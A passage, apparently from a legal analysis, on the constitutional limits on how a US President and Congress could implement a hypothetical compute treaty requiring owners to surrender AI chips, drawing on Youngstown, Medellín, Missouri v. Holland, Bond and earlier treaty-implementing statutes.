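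Jackson judged the steel seizure by the last of these tests, because Congress had already legislated on seizures and Truman had ignored its procedures. He also rejected the government's argument that Truman, having sent troops to Korea on his own authority, had power to seize the means of supplying them. Jackson could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a President expand his control at home through a military venture abroad. A President who claimed power over American data centres because he had made a deal with Beijing would be making much the same argument. A treaty would at least have the Senate's consent, which Truman's deployment lacked.

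Two other opinions in the case are more useful to a President. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, listed the United Nations Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty, along with defence statutes and military spending, among the commitments that made continued steel production necessary. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought that a President had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down for that type of crisis, but that where Congress had laid down none, the President's power depended on how grave the crisis was. A President who believed that AI threatened human survival would cite Clark, but Clark wrote only for himself, and Vinson's argument attracted three votes.

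### President Bush's memorandum

In *Medellín*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied Jackson's categories to a President trying to carry out a treaty. In a February 2005 memorandum, President Bush declared that the United States would comply with the International Court's *Avena* judgment "by having State courts give effect to the decision". Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Bush's reasons, including protecting relations with other countries, were "plainly compelling", but held that the memorandum did not bind the Texas courts. Justice Stevens did not join Roberts's opinion but agreed on that point.

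Roberts concluded that the President cannot, on his own, turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. The government had argued that treaties requiring the United States to obey the judgment implicitly authorised the President to ensure that it did. Roberts reasoned that the Senate consents to a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that it will have no domestic effect of its own, so a President who gives it that effect by himself contradicts that understanding. He therefore put the memorandum in Jackson's weakest category, for action against the will of Congress.

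This reasoning would apply more strongly to a compute treaty that the Senate had expressly declared not self-executing, because courts would not have to infer what the senators understood.

The government also argued that Congress had acquiesced, since it had not objected when earlier Presidents dealt with the International Court's rulings. Roberts replied that acquiescence matters only where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority. In any case, none of those Presidents had tried to turn a ruling into domestic law. After a 2001 judgment about German prisoners, the State Department only sent letters encouraging states to consider the consular convention when deciding on clemency. In 1998 the International Court called for a delay in Virginia's execution of a Paraguayan. The Secretary of State asked the governor for a stay, and the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that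 the government could use "only persuasion".

A future administration could try to distinguish *Medellín v. Texas*. President Bush's memorandum in that case required state courts to reopen final criminal judgments, and Chief Justice Roberts stressed how deeply that intruded on the states' authority. He also limited the ruling to the judgment and memorandum before the Court. An order to surrender chips would be addressed to private companies and might not displace any state law. But it would still impose a legal duty that no legislature had enacted, and in *Youngstown* the Court protected private companies from that kind of order.

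Roberts left the President free to comply with a treaty by other constitutional means. Under a compute treaty, the President could probably direct federal agencies to relocate their own clusters. He could also ask companies to move theirs voluntarily, as in the White House accord. A few large companies, which own a great many chips, might agree. But Article V of the MIRI draft applies to every covered cluster, so the United States would breach the treaty if one university with three servers refused.

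### Enforcing a self-executing treaty

If the treaty itself made surrender a legal duty, the main objection to Bush's memorandum in *Medellín* would not apply. The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", but that clause could not support the memorandum because the *Avena* judgment was not domestic law. A self-executing treaty is domestic law, so a President who enforced it would be executing the law.

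The best-known early example is the surrender of a sailor to Britain in 1799. In September 1797 the crew of the British frigate *Hermione* mutinied, killed the principal officers and took the ship to a Spanish port. In February 1799 a man who called himself Robbins was jailed in Charleston, South Carolina, on suspicion of taking part. A former *Hermione* midshipman swore that the prisoner was Thomas Nash, one of the leading mutineers. Britain asked for him under Article 27 of the Jay Treaty of 1794, in which each country promised to hand over people charged with murder or forgery if there was enough evidence to hold them for trial. Congress had passed no statute on how to carry out such surrenders. The Secretary of State wrote to the federal judge, Thomas Bee, that President John Adams "advises and requests" him to hand the prisoner over.

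The prisoner swore that he was Jonathan Robbins of Danbury, Connecticut, that the *Hermione*'s crew had forced him into British service, and that he had not helped the mutineers. His lawyers argued that a treaty could not deprive an American of a jury trial. In *United States v. Robins* (1799), Judge Bee of the U.S. District Court for South Carolina held that the jury guarantees covered only crimes committed in the United States and that Article 27 applied to citizens and foreigners alike. Neither the treaty nor any statute specified which branch of government should act. Bee therefore relied on the Constitution's grant of judicial power over cases arising under treaties, and ordered the marshal to deliver the prisoner. Federal troops took him from the courthouse to a British naval officer, and the British later hanged him.

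Adams's opponents accused him of sacrificing an American to a foreign power. Beveridge, in *Life of John Marshall*, describes the affair as their main line of attack in Congress before the 1800 presidential election. Marshall, then a member of the House and soon to be Chief Justice, defended Adams by arguing that a treaty is a law, that the President must execute the laws, and that until Congress prescribed a method, the executive had to keep the nation's promise by whatever means it had. Marshall's argument is the strongest one for a President who wants to enforce a self-executing compute treaty without waiting for Congress.

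But Marshall's argument went further than what Adams had done. Adams made a request, and Judge Bee, who already had the prisoner in custody, examined the evidence and gave the order. Bee had at first thought the matter was for the executive, but concluded that it was for the courts. The case is therefore stronger support for a President who asks a court to apply a treaty than for one who acts alone. Man argues in *Extradition and Article III* that Marshall's view of presidential power was wrong, and that a unanimous Supreme Court had already rejected his view of what federal courts could hear.

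Later extradition practice also moved towards legislation. In 1847 a New York opinion, *In re Metzger*, discussed an English ruling that judges could hold a fugitive under a treaty with France only as a statute provided. The comparison had limited weight because English law gives treaties less domestic force than the Supremacy Clause does. But Congress passed a general extradition statute in 1848, and American officials no longer had to improvise a procedure as Adams and Bee had.

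The surrender of Robbins under a treaty, without a statute, does not settle whether the President could order the surrender of chips in the same way. A supporter of presidential power might argue that it does, because Robbins was hanged, which is a greater harm than losing hardware. But his surrender was a single transaction between two governments, about a named person whom one of them accused of murder. A chip order would take property from many owners whom nobody had accused of anything, and it would reorganise a domestic industry that Congress has the power to regulate. Black considered seizing private property to keep production going "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

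*Youngstown* would not settle the matter, because no law authorized Truman's seizure of the steel mills, while this President would have a treaty with the force of law. A court would probably look at how much the treaty left to the President's discretion. If the text specified the chips, the deadline and the place of delivery, the President would be enforcing a rule. If it let him choose which companies had to surrender hardware and on what terms, his order would look much more like Truman's.

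The treaty might also limit the President's methods. In his *Youngstown* opinion, Justice Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about a statute that allowed seizures of ships sailing to French ports. The President's instructions covered other ships as well, and Chief Justice Marshall held that they could not make an unlawful seizure lawful. A treaty clause directing the Attorney General to seek court orders against owners could limit the President in the same way. He would then have trouble justifying the use of soldiers to seize hardware from a data centre.

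Justice William Douglas set a stricter condition in *Youngstown*. He reasoned that a government seizure is a taking that requires payment, and that only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorise the seizure or make it lawful afterwards. Under that rule, even a well-drafted self-executing treaty would not be enough to authorise a seizure. Black's opinion for the Court did not rely on this argument, although Douglas thought the two were consistent.

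### Executive agreements and private claims

A President who could not get 67 votes in a full Senate might consider a sole executive agreement. The Supreme Court has allowed such agreements to override private claims. Two of the leading cases arose from American recognition of the Soviet Union in 1933. As part of the accompanying settlement, the Soviet government assigned the United States its claims to Russian assets in America.

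In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the American government sought money that a Russian metal company had deposited with a private banker in New York before the Soviet government nationalised the company. In *United States v. Pink* (1942), it sought the remaining assets of a Russian insurance company's New York branch, which state courts had wanted to distribute to foreign creditors. The Supreme Court held in both cases that the agreement with the Soviet government was valid without the Senate's consent and that state policy could not override it.

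Neither case required Americans to give up their own equipment. The banker held a customer's deposit and owed it to somebody, and the state official in *Pink* held a foreign company's assets. The agreements decided who should receive property that already had a foreign owner.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is a closer case because an American company lost something. After Iranians took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on foreign threats. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, sued Iran for about $3.4 million in unpaid fees and obtained attachments, court orders that reserved Iranian assets to pay any judgment. Under the January 1981 agreement that freed the hostages, the United States promised to cancel these attachments, end the lawsuits and send the claims to a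 new international tribunal.

The Court upheld the President's cancellation of the attachments and transfer of the assets because IEEPA authorised both. No statute expressly authorised him to suspend lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension too, because it treated the long, unbroken practice of Presidents settling Americans' claims against foreign governments as a sign that Congress consented. The practice dated from 1799. Congress had known about it and had passed statutes that assumed it would continue, including one in 1949 that set up a procedure for distributing settlement money.

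Bush's lawyers relied on all three cases in *Medellín*. The Supreme Court limited those cases to agreements that settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals. Roberts repeated a warning from *Dames & Moore* that past practice "does not, by itself, create power". Bush could not show a long practice of presidents giving orders to state courts, and the government had called his memorandum unprecedented.

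An agreement to collect chips would be further from the settled practice than the agreement in *Dames & Moore* was. The engineering company in that case had a dispute with Iran, needed the US government's help to resolve it, and could still pursue its claim before the tribunal. A chip owner has no dispute with China that the President could settle. These cases also show no practice of Presidents taking working equipment from Americans by agreement with another country, so Congress would have had little to acquiesce in.

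A sole executive agreement might avoid one of the difficulties in *Medellín*. Because the Senate would not have voted on it, no senators' understanding would count against the President, and he could argue that Congress had simply been silent. That argument would probably still fail, because Roberts wrote that the executive and the legislature must act together to give an international obligation domestic effect. The only exception he discussed was the settlement of claims.

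### Emergency statutes after *Learning Resources*

A President could also look for authority in a broadly worded emergency law, but the U.S. Supreme Court made that harder in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which allows a President to "regulate" imports during such an emergency. The Court held, six to three, that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The majority also called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow", which makes that case an even weaker basis for claiming new powers.

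The six justices in the majority disagreed about how clearly Congress must authorise the President's actions. Roberts and two others wrote that a President who claims an extraordinary power must point to "clear congressional authorization", even in an emergency. They applied this rule to tariffs despite the effect on foreign relations, but left room for a different approach to other foreign affairs powers. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. The dissenters would have read the President's foreign affairs powers more generously. No majority therefore endorsed a clear-authorisation rule that would apply to a chip order based on vague statutory language, but the order would still have to fit the statute's words.

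The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a poor fit because it covers property in which a foreign country or its nationals have some interest, and many American companies' chips would not qualify. If an existing statute did authorise seizing such hardware, the question would change, because the President would be acting with Congress's approval.

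## Why money, criminal penalties and enforcement need Congress

Under a self-executing surrender clause, an owner who kept a covered cluster would be breaking federal law. The government would still need money to collect and store the chips and run the programme, and it would want a way to punish owners who hid hardware. Most lawyers accept that a treaty cannot provide money or create crimes. The limit on money comes from the text of the Constitution, but the limit on crimes has weaker support, mostly long practice and dicta (remarks a court did not need to make to decide the case).

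### Money

Under the Appropriations Clause, in Article I, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". The first dispute over what this meant for treaties came in 1796, after the Senate had consented to the Jay Treaty, some of whose provisions needed funds. According to FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution*, which reproduces the Library of Congress's commentary, everyone seems to have conceded that the money required a vote of Congress, but they disagreed about whether Congress could refuse. Supporters of the treaty argued that it was already the law of the land, so the House had to pay. James Madison and Albert Gallatin led the members who thought the House could decide for itself.

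The House approved the money on 30 April 1796 by 51 votes to 48. In a resolution, it also disclaimed any part in making treaties but claimed a right to judge whether carrying one out was worthwhile. Congress appears to have followed this precedent on appropriations ever since.

The resolution claimed that a treaty on any subject within Congress's powers, not just money, needs a statute to carry it out. That would include commerce, and therefore most rules about chips. Later practice supports this broader claim for tariffs, where the House has always insisted on legislation. For subjects other than money and tariffs, FindLaw calls the need for a statute debatable.

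A federal court in Michigan stated the rule about money in *Turner v. American Baptist Missionary Union* (1852). An 1836 treaty with Native American tribes had reserved 160 acres where Baptist missionaries had put up buildings, and promised the missionaries the proceeds when the government sold the land. A settler claimed part of the tract, and the missionaries sued to remove him. The court wrote that a treaty promising money is no more a law than a bill the President has not signed. It said that members of Congress could use their own judgment to grant or withhold the money, and it presumed that foreign governments knew this.

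The dispute in *Turner* was about land, and the court could have decided it without discussing appropriations. It reasoned that neither the state of Michigan nor a settler could claim the tract, because the treaty had already set it aside. But the treaty could not authorize paying the missionaries their proceeds.

In February 1852 Congress appropriated $3.18 million to pay Mexico an instalment, with interest, that the United States owed under the 1848 peace treaty. The treaty had established the debt, but Treasury officials still needed a statute before they could pay it.

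### Crimes

The best-known judicial statement about crimes comes from *The Over the Top* (1925), a Prohibition case in the federal district court in Connecticut. The case was named for a British schooner that had been selling whisky off the New England coast. In October 1924 an undercover revenue agent bought 25 cases from the ship for $550, about 19 miles from shore. The coast guard seized the ship the next day, and the government asked the court to order the ship and its cargo forfeited.

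The tariff laws the government cited reached at most 12 miles out to sea, so it also relied on a 1924 treaty in which Britain agreed not to object if American officers seized suspected liquor ships within an hour's sailing of the coast. The Supreme Court later applied this treaty in *Cook* to limit an American power of seizure. In *The Over the Top*, the government instead wanted to use the treaty to make foreign sailors liable for something no statute prohibited.

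Judge Thomas dismissed the case. "It is not the function of treaties to enact the fiscal or criminal law," he wrote, and for that purpose "no treaty is self-executing". He held only that this particular treaty had not created a new crime, although lawyers often quote those broader statements as if they were the ruling. He did not decide whether the President and the Senate could ever create a crime by treaty, a question that "fortunately we need not discuss".

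His reasons are still useful. He listed treaties on liquor sales in Alaska, the slave trade, submarine cables and seal hunting, and noted that Congress had passed penal laws to carry out each one. Even the Eighteenth Amendment, which put Prohibition in the Constitution, could not support a prosecution until Congress defined the offence and set a penalty. He thought a treaty could hardly do more than a constitutional amendment.

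Thomas also treated forfeiture like prosecution, reasoning that facts that could not support an indictment could not support a penalty either. A treaty drafter who could not threaten prison might try to make hidden AI clusters subject to forfeiture without payment. On Thomas's reasoning, forfeiture would need a statute too.

Other courts disagreed about the liquor treaty, but mostly about its meaning. In *The Pictonian* (1924), a federal court in New York had accepted that Britain could consent to the wider reach of American law over its ships. Thomas declined to follow it. In 1926 a federal appeals court sided with him in *Hennings v. United States*, finding no sign that the two countries had meant to extend American criminal law beyond three miles.

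A later statement, in the Ninth Circuit's *Hopson v. Kreps* (1980), is also dictum. In 1977 the International Whaling Commission, which sets hunting quotas under a 1946 treaty, ended an exemption that had let Alaskan Eskimos hunt bowhead whales for food. The Commerce Department adopted matching regulations under a 1949 statute, and the whalers challenged them. The court held that judges could decide whether the department had gone beyond the statute. It remarked, in explaining why the statute mattered, that treaty regulations which penalise individuals "are generally considered to require domestic legislation". It cited a book by the scholar Louis Henkin and did not examine the point further, since Congress had already legislated.

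The strongest support for the rule may be *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), which did not involve a treaty. The Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot punish conduct as a crime until Congress has made it one, fixed the punishment and given a court jurisdiction. The Court was rejecting crimes invented by judges, so a treaty that defined an offence precisely would raise a different question. Still, a prosecutor who charged a chip owner under a treaty alone would be doing something no American court has clearly allowed.

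### The Panama Canal case

Congress's power over a subject does not always exclude the treaty power. The main authority for this is the D.C. Circuit's *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), in which sixty members of the House tried to stop President Carter from transferring the Panama Canal to Panama by treaty. The Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, and the members argued that the transfer therefore needed a vote in both houses.

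The appeals court rejected the argument by comparing the wording of different clauses. The property clause says Congress "shall have Power" to dispose of federal property, without making that power exclusive. The Constitution uses the same wording to give Congress power over foreign commerce, which treaties often deal with. The Appropriations Clause, by contrast, allows federal money to be spent only through appropriations made by law. The court also relied on the Constitutional Convention of 1787, which rejected a proposal to require the legislature's approval for treaties that gave up territory.

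In *Edwards*, the court held that a treaty can transfer federal property without the House's approval. Its remarks about money are dicta, but they are firm. It called a statute appropriating the funds "indispensable". It was a little more cautious about taxes, writing that the House's sole power to originate revenue bills "appears" to prevent a treaty from imposing a tax. A compute treaty that funded its facilities through a levy on chip owners would probably fail for that reason.

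Judge MacKinnon dissented, objecting that the treaty would give away property worth $8 billion without a House vote. He would have treated disposing of property like taxing and spending, but he agreed with the majority that a treaty cannot appropriate money. He also quoted Henkin's statement that a President cannot enact "criminal laws to enforce an arms embargo", a close parallel to chip controls. The judges disagreed about whether Henkin was referring to treaties or only to a President acting alone.

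The majority's method supports the rule about crimes less strongly than the rule about money. No clause of the Constitution reserves criminal law to Congress the way the Appropriations Clause reserves spending. If the wording of the clauses were the only test, a treaty might be able to create an offence. The argument that it cannot has to rest on the long practice that Thomas described and on the principle in *Hudson and Goodwin*.

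*Edwards* would support a compute treaty mainly after the government had acquired the chips. The President and the Senate could then agree to hand them to another country, and perhaps to destroy them, without the House's approval. The case does not show that a treaty can take chips from private owners, because the United States already held the property it was giving to Panama.

Under the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement, courts treat a treaty provision as non-self-executing to the extent that the Constitution requires a statute to carry it out, whatever the treaty makers intended. It is settled that spending requires a statute. The institute's 1987 restatement reported more cautiously that people had assumed criminal penalties do too, which fairly describes the case law. The uncertainty about criminal penalties may not matter much in practice, since an administration would be reluctant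 to let a major arms control agreement depend on the first prosecution under a treaty without a statute.

### A surrender duty without a statute

A self-executing clause that ordered owners to deliver their clusters could have some effect even without a statute. Government lawyers are already paid and can already go to court. If a judge ordered a company to deliver its chips and it refused, the judge could fine it or jail its managers for contempt of court, a power Congress gave federal courts long ago.

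Court orders enforced through contempt might be enough for the largest data centres, whose owners are easy to find and have a lot to lose by defying a court. Such orders would work badly against a small firm with three servers in a back room, because the government would have to discover the servers and sue the firm before contempt became a threat. Until then, an owner who hid chips would risk only an order to do what the treaty already required, so many owners might wait until the government found them.

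The treaty could also order owners to report their chips, but without penalties, compliance would depend heavily on their goodwill. Existing law punishes people who knowingly lie to federal officials, but not necessarily owners who never file a report. The register that the MIRI draft would require within 120 days would therefore be least complete for the small clusters that intelligence agencies are least likely to know about.

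The treaty probably could not set up a new chip agency, because the Constitution leaves it to Congress to create federal offices by law. The President could give the work to the Commerce Department, which already controls chip exports, but Congress gave its staff their powers and budget for other tasks. The Congressional Research Service (2015), which advises Congress, notes that many agreements may need legislation to give American bodies the authority to enforce them.

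The government would need money almost immediately for transport, guards, electricity and perhaps new buildings. Federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, so they could not sign the contracts first and ask for funds later. Owners who won compensation in court could draw on a standing fund for judgments, but officials could not use that fund to run a data centre.

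The United States would also owe money to the treaty organisation. Scher and colleagues propose that members of its Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, fund its regular budget. The two countries would agree on their shares. If Congress refused to pay the American share, the organisation could lose a large part of its budget in its first year, when it would have the most chips to find and inspect.

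A President could avoid spending federal money on moving and storing the chips through a treaty that requires owners to deliver them at their own expense and pay a private data centre for space. But this would increase the burden on owners and strengthen their constitutional claims, and the government would still need money to pay inspectors.

### How earlier treaties reached companies

American practice confirms that a treaty that regulates an industry needs a statute. Congress passed laws to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and the Additional Protocol to American companies. The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a country's nuclear activities and lets it visit more sites.

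The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass criminal laws against the conduct it bans. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 made it a crime for anyone to make, possess or use a chemical weapon, and prosecutors later charged Carol Anne Bond under that provision. More important for ordinary chemical companies, the Act requires firms that make, process, consume or trade in listed chemicals to keep records, report to the government and admit international inspectors, who need consent or a warrant. Under the original Act, refusing an inspection can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and a knowing refusal can bring up to a year in prison. The Act also made the State Department the national authority that deals with the treaty organisation.

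Congress added Title VI to the Clean Air Act in 1990 to carry out the Montreal Protocol. Title VI required companies to report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produced, imported and exported, and to stop making most of the worst ones by 2000. Until then, they needed tradable allowances. Technicians had to capture refrigerants instead of venting them, and manufacturers had to label certain products. The EPA could enforce these rules with the fines and prison terms already in the Clean Air Act. Congress also told the agency to speed up the phase-out if the protocol's members agreed on an earlier date, which is one way to handle a treaty body that changes a threshold.

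The Additional Protocol statute of 2006 requires less of companies. It lets the government require private firms to report on activities such as uranium mining, research on nuclear fuel and the manufacture of specialised equipment. Firms must keep records and can face civil and criminal penalties if they wilfully refuse to report. The IAEA can ask to visit a site, but the visit again requires consent or a warrant. The government went to Congress for these powers even though the statute doesn't make anyone give up equipment.

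Each statute took Congress much longer than 120 days:

| Agreement | Senate consent | Statute signed | Days between | Entry into force for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 April 1997 | 21 October 1998 | 545 | 29 April 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol | 14 March 1988 | 15 November 1990 | 976 | 1 January 1989 |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 31 March 2004 | 18 December 2006 | 992 | 6 January 2009 |

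The MIRI draft's deadline runs from entry into force, so the last column matters more than the delay after the Senate's vote. The chemical weapons statute came 540 days after the convention took effect, four and a half times the period the draft allows. The convention required countries to make their first declarations about industry within 30 days, but even after the statute passed, companies did not know exactly what to report until the Commerce Department issued its detailed rules on 30 December 1999. If the rules for a compute treaty took as long, the United States would be in breach of its central promise for more than two years while asking China to keep the same promise on time.

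The United States could start carrying out the Montreal Protocol on time because the Clean Air Act already let the EPA regulate substances that might damage the ozone layer. The EPA used that power to issue production limits in August 1988, five months after the Senate's vote and before the protocol took effect. Those limits predated Title VI, which came 683 days after the protocol took effect. No comparable statute clearly allows an agency to collect privately owned AI chips.

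The government reversed this order for the Additional Protocol. The President completed ratification only after Congress had passed the statute and agencies had written their rules, so the law was in place 750 days before the agreement took effect. This avoided a breach, but the process took almost five years from the Senate's vote. People who think superintelligence could arrive within a few years would not want to wait that long.

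Congress may be able to meet a short deadline despite these delays. None of the three agreements dealt with something most legislators considered an immediate emergency. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0, and the statute still took more than two and a half years. Congress passed the Patriot Act, a long and complicated security law, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A government frightened enough to sign a compute treaty might get a statute just as quickly, although a statute written that fast could give owners more to challenge in court.

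All three implementing statutes also passed as parts of larger laws. The chemical weapons Act was attached to a large spending bill, Title VI was part of a general revision of air pollution law, and the Additional Protocol statute passed with a law on nuclear cooperation with India. A chip statute might also need to be part of a larger bill, which its supporters would have to wait for or put together themselves.

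The safest course would be to draft the statute while negotiators were still working on the treaty. Congress could pass it with a clause that delayed its main duties until the treaty took effect, and could fund facilities and inspectors in the same bill. The President would then delay the final act of ratification until the agencies' rules were ready. Owners would get more than 120 days' warning, so as soon as the statute passed, it would also have to restrict transfers and require owners to register their chips.

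## How far Congress can go in carrying out a treaty

A statute carrying out a compute treaty would need its own basis in the Constitution, which lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate and leaves the rest to the states. The list does not mention computing hardware, so Congress would rely on its power to regulate commerce and its power to pass laws necessary and proper for carrying out treaties. The commerce power would very probably be enough for chips. The treaty-based power, which rests mainly on a 1920 case about migratory birds, could still matter if the Supreme Court narrowed the commerce power.

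### *Missouri v. Holland*

In 1913 Congress limited when hunters could shoot migratory birds and how many each hunter could kill. Two federal district courts held the law unconstitutional. They accepted that each state owned the wild birds within its borders on behalf of its people, and that Congress had no power to displace the state's control.

Senator Elihu Root had suggested getting round the problem by signing a treaty first. According to the casebook chapter *Missouri v. Holland*, which summarises a history by Clement Vose, the Justice Department was unwilling to press the 1913 law before the Supreme Court, so a treaty seemed more prudent. The United States signed one in 1916 with Britain, which handled Canada's foreign policy. The treaty set closed seasons for hunting, and both governments agreed to take the measures needed to carry it out or to propose them to their legislatures.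 In July 1918 Congress passed the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which banned killing, capturing or selling the birds except as the Secretary of Agriculture's regulations allowed.

A federal game warden named Ray Holland had caught Missouri's attorney general, Frank McAllister, poaching ducks. The state sued to stop Holland from enforcing the Act, arguing that it invaded powers the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against Missouri in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes.

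Holmes reasoned that the Tenth Amendment reserves only powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, and the Constitution expressly gives that government the power to make treaties. If the treaty was valid, there could be "no dispute" that the statute was also valid, as a necessary and proper means of carrying it out. Holmes rejected Missouri's argument that a treaty could not do what Congress could not do unaided. He wrote that there might be urgent national problems that an act of Congress could not deal with alone but that "a treaty followed by such an act" could.

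In Missouri v. Holland, Justice Holmes accepted that the treaty power had limits but found none that applied. He wrote that the migratory bird treaty did not contravene any "prohibitory words" in the Constitution, and that Missouri relied instead on "some invisible radiation" from the Tenth Amendment. He considered the birds a national interest of nearly the first importance, which the United States could protect only by acting with another country. Supporters of a compute treaty would say the same about preventing superintelligence.

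*Holland* is weaker support for a treaty without a statute, because Missouri was challenging the 1918 Act, with its regulations and federal wardens. Kansas, which filed a brief supporting Missouri, pointed out that the treaty itself closed no season between 31 December and 10 March and only promised later legislation for those weeks. The federal government's lawyers cited *Foster* to argue that Congress may legislate to give effect to a treaty that is "only promissory". Holmes likewise wrote of a treaty "followed by" an act. The case would therefore give little help to a President who tried to collect chips without a statute.

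Holmes's reasoning about ownership does not carry over to chips. He called Missouri's claim to own the birds "a slender reed" because possession is the beginning of ownership and nobody possesses a wild bird, but the owner of a server rack plainly possesses it. The Fifth Amendment's rule on taking private property is also written in "prohibitory words," so *Holland* does not let Congress avoid it.

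Senator John Bricker of Ohio led a campaign in the 1950s to reverse *Holland* by amending the Constitution. One version of his amendment would have given treaties domestic effect "only through legislation which would be valid in the absence of a treaty". That wording would have overturned the decision and also ended self-executing treaties, since every treaty would have needed a statute. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland (1920)* (2006) recounts that a version of the amendment came within one vote of passing the Senate. The Eisenhower administration helped defeat the amendment by assuring senators that it did not intend to use treaties to regulate domestic matters.

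### *Bond v. United States*

A prosecution under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the closest model for a chip statute, gave the Supreme Court a chance to reconsider *Holland*. Carol Anne Bond was a Pennsylvania microbiologist whose husband had fathered a child with her close friend. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's doorknob, car door and mailbox, hoping to give her a rash. The friend once burned her thumb slightly. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

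According to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*, all nine justices sided with Bond in 2014, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six, avoided the constitutional question by reading the Act narrowly. Its definition of a chemical weapon covered almost any chemical that could kill, incapacitate or permanently harm someone, unless the person had it for a peaceful purpose. Read literally, this would have made many household products potential chemical weapons and most poisonings federal crimes. Roberts required a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes, which states normally prosecute, and found none in such general words. He did not excuse what Bond had done, according to SCOTUSblog, but thought state law could deal with it.

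The other three justices thought the Act clearly covered Bond, so they had to decide whether Congress could pass it. They relied on different limits:

- Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have limited Congress. The Necessary and Proper Clause lets it pass laws for carrying out the power "to make Treaties", and in his view that power is spent once a treaty exists. Congress could pay for negotiators and their travel, but to carry out the finished treaty it would need one of its other powers.
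- Thomas, joined by Scalia and for the most part by Justice Samuel Alito, would have limited treaties themselves. He thought the treaty power covers dealings with other nations and does not extend to purely domestic affairs.
- Alito, writing alone, asked whether a treaty's subject is a matter of legitimate international concern. Controlling real chemical weapons was, but if the convention required the United States to criminalise conduct like Bond's, it went too far, and the Act could not rest on it.

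The main duties in a compute treaty would probably satisfy both Thomas and Alito. The treaty would be a reciprocal bargain with China and other countries over a danger that none of them could contain alone, and it resembles arms control, which governments have long handled by treaty. The MIRI draft covers small clusters because someone could combine them for a prohibited training run. Owners could still argue that three servers in a university basement are a local matter, like Bond's few stolen laboratory chemicals, but those chemicals posed no comparable risk to other countries.

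Scalia's limit is the more serious one for a chip statute because it applies no matter how international the subject is. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* counts only two justices for his reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause, which it calls "crabbed", compared with three for some limit that courts could enforce on the treaty power. Scalia and three members of the majority have since left the Court, so the 2014 votes are a poor guide to how it would rule now.

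### Whether a treaty can enlarge Congress's powers

The law professor Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz had developed Scalia's argument years earlier. When the decision came out, he called the point about the statute's wording "relatively uninteresting" and the one about Congress's power "extremely important".

His case against *Holland* starts from the text. Read together, the two clauses let Congress pass laws for carrying into execution the power to make treaties, which he distinguishes from carrying out treaties already made. He also argues from the structure of the Constitution, which gives Congress a fixed list of powers that only an amendment approved by three quarters of the states can lengthen. Under *Holland*, the President and two thirds of the senators present could in effect lengthen that list by finding a foreign government willing to sign a treaty. They might seek out treaties for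 that purpose, as the United States arguably did with the migratory bird treaty. Scalia warned that Congress would be "one treaty away" from a general power to regulate anything.

Defenders of *Holland* answer that carrying out a power usually includes making its exercise effective. Chief Justice Marshall gave the example of the post office in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). The Constitution mentions only a power to "establish" post offices and post roads, but everyone accepted that Congress could also have the mail carried and punish people who stole it. On the same reasoning, a power to make treaties includes a power to keep them. In *Neely v. Henkel* (1901), the Supreme Court had already said that Congress could pass laws to give a treaty "efficacy".

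Rosenkranz's argument also faces a historical objection. Before the Constitution, the national government could sign treaties but could not make the states obey them, and Virginia's treatment of British creditors in *Ware* was one result. The framers wanted to end that weakness, so it would be odd if they had let the new government make treaties it had no power to carry out. Rosenkranz's supporters can respond that the Supremacy Clause solved the problem by making treaties binding on state judges, and that Congress can carry out most treaties under its ordinary powers.

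Rosenkranz's textual argument seems the weaker part of his case, because Marshall's reading of "establish" fits "make" so well. The fear of unlimited power is harder to dismiss. Alito's test would address that fear with fewer drawbacks, since it would invalidate treaties on improper subjects but leave Congress free to carry out the others.

Scalia's reading would also have a strange effect on a compute treaty, because it limits what Congress can do but not what a self-executing treaty can do. A surrender duty beyond Congress's ordinary powers might be valid in a self-executing treaty made by the President and the Senate, but invalid in a statute that the House had also approved. Negotiators would then have a reason to put the duty in the treaty itself rather than leave it to legislation. Rosenkranz's supporters could answer that a treaty sets one rule that another country has agreed to, while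 a new legislative power would let Congress keep writing rules on the subject. Even so, an argument for limited government would allow more to be done through the less representative process.

### Lower courts since *Bond*

Lower courts have kept applying *Holland*, mainly in prosecutions of Americans who sexually abused children abroad. A protocol to the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child requires member countries to criminalise child prostitution and child pornography. A federal statute goes further by punishing Americans for abuse abroad that involves no payment.

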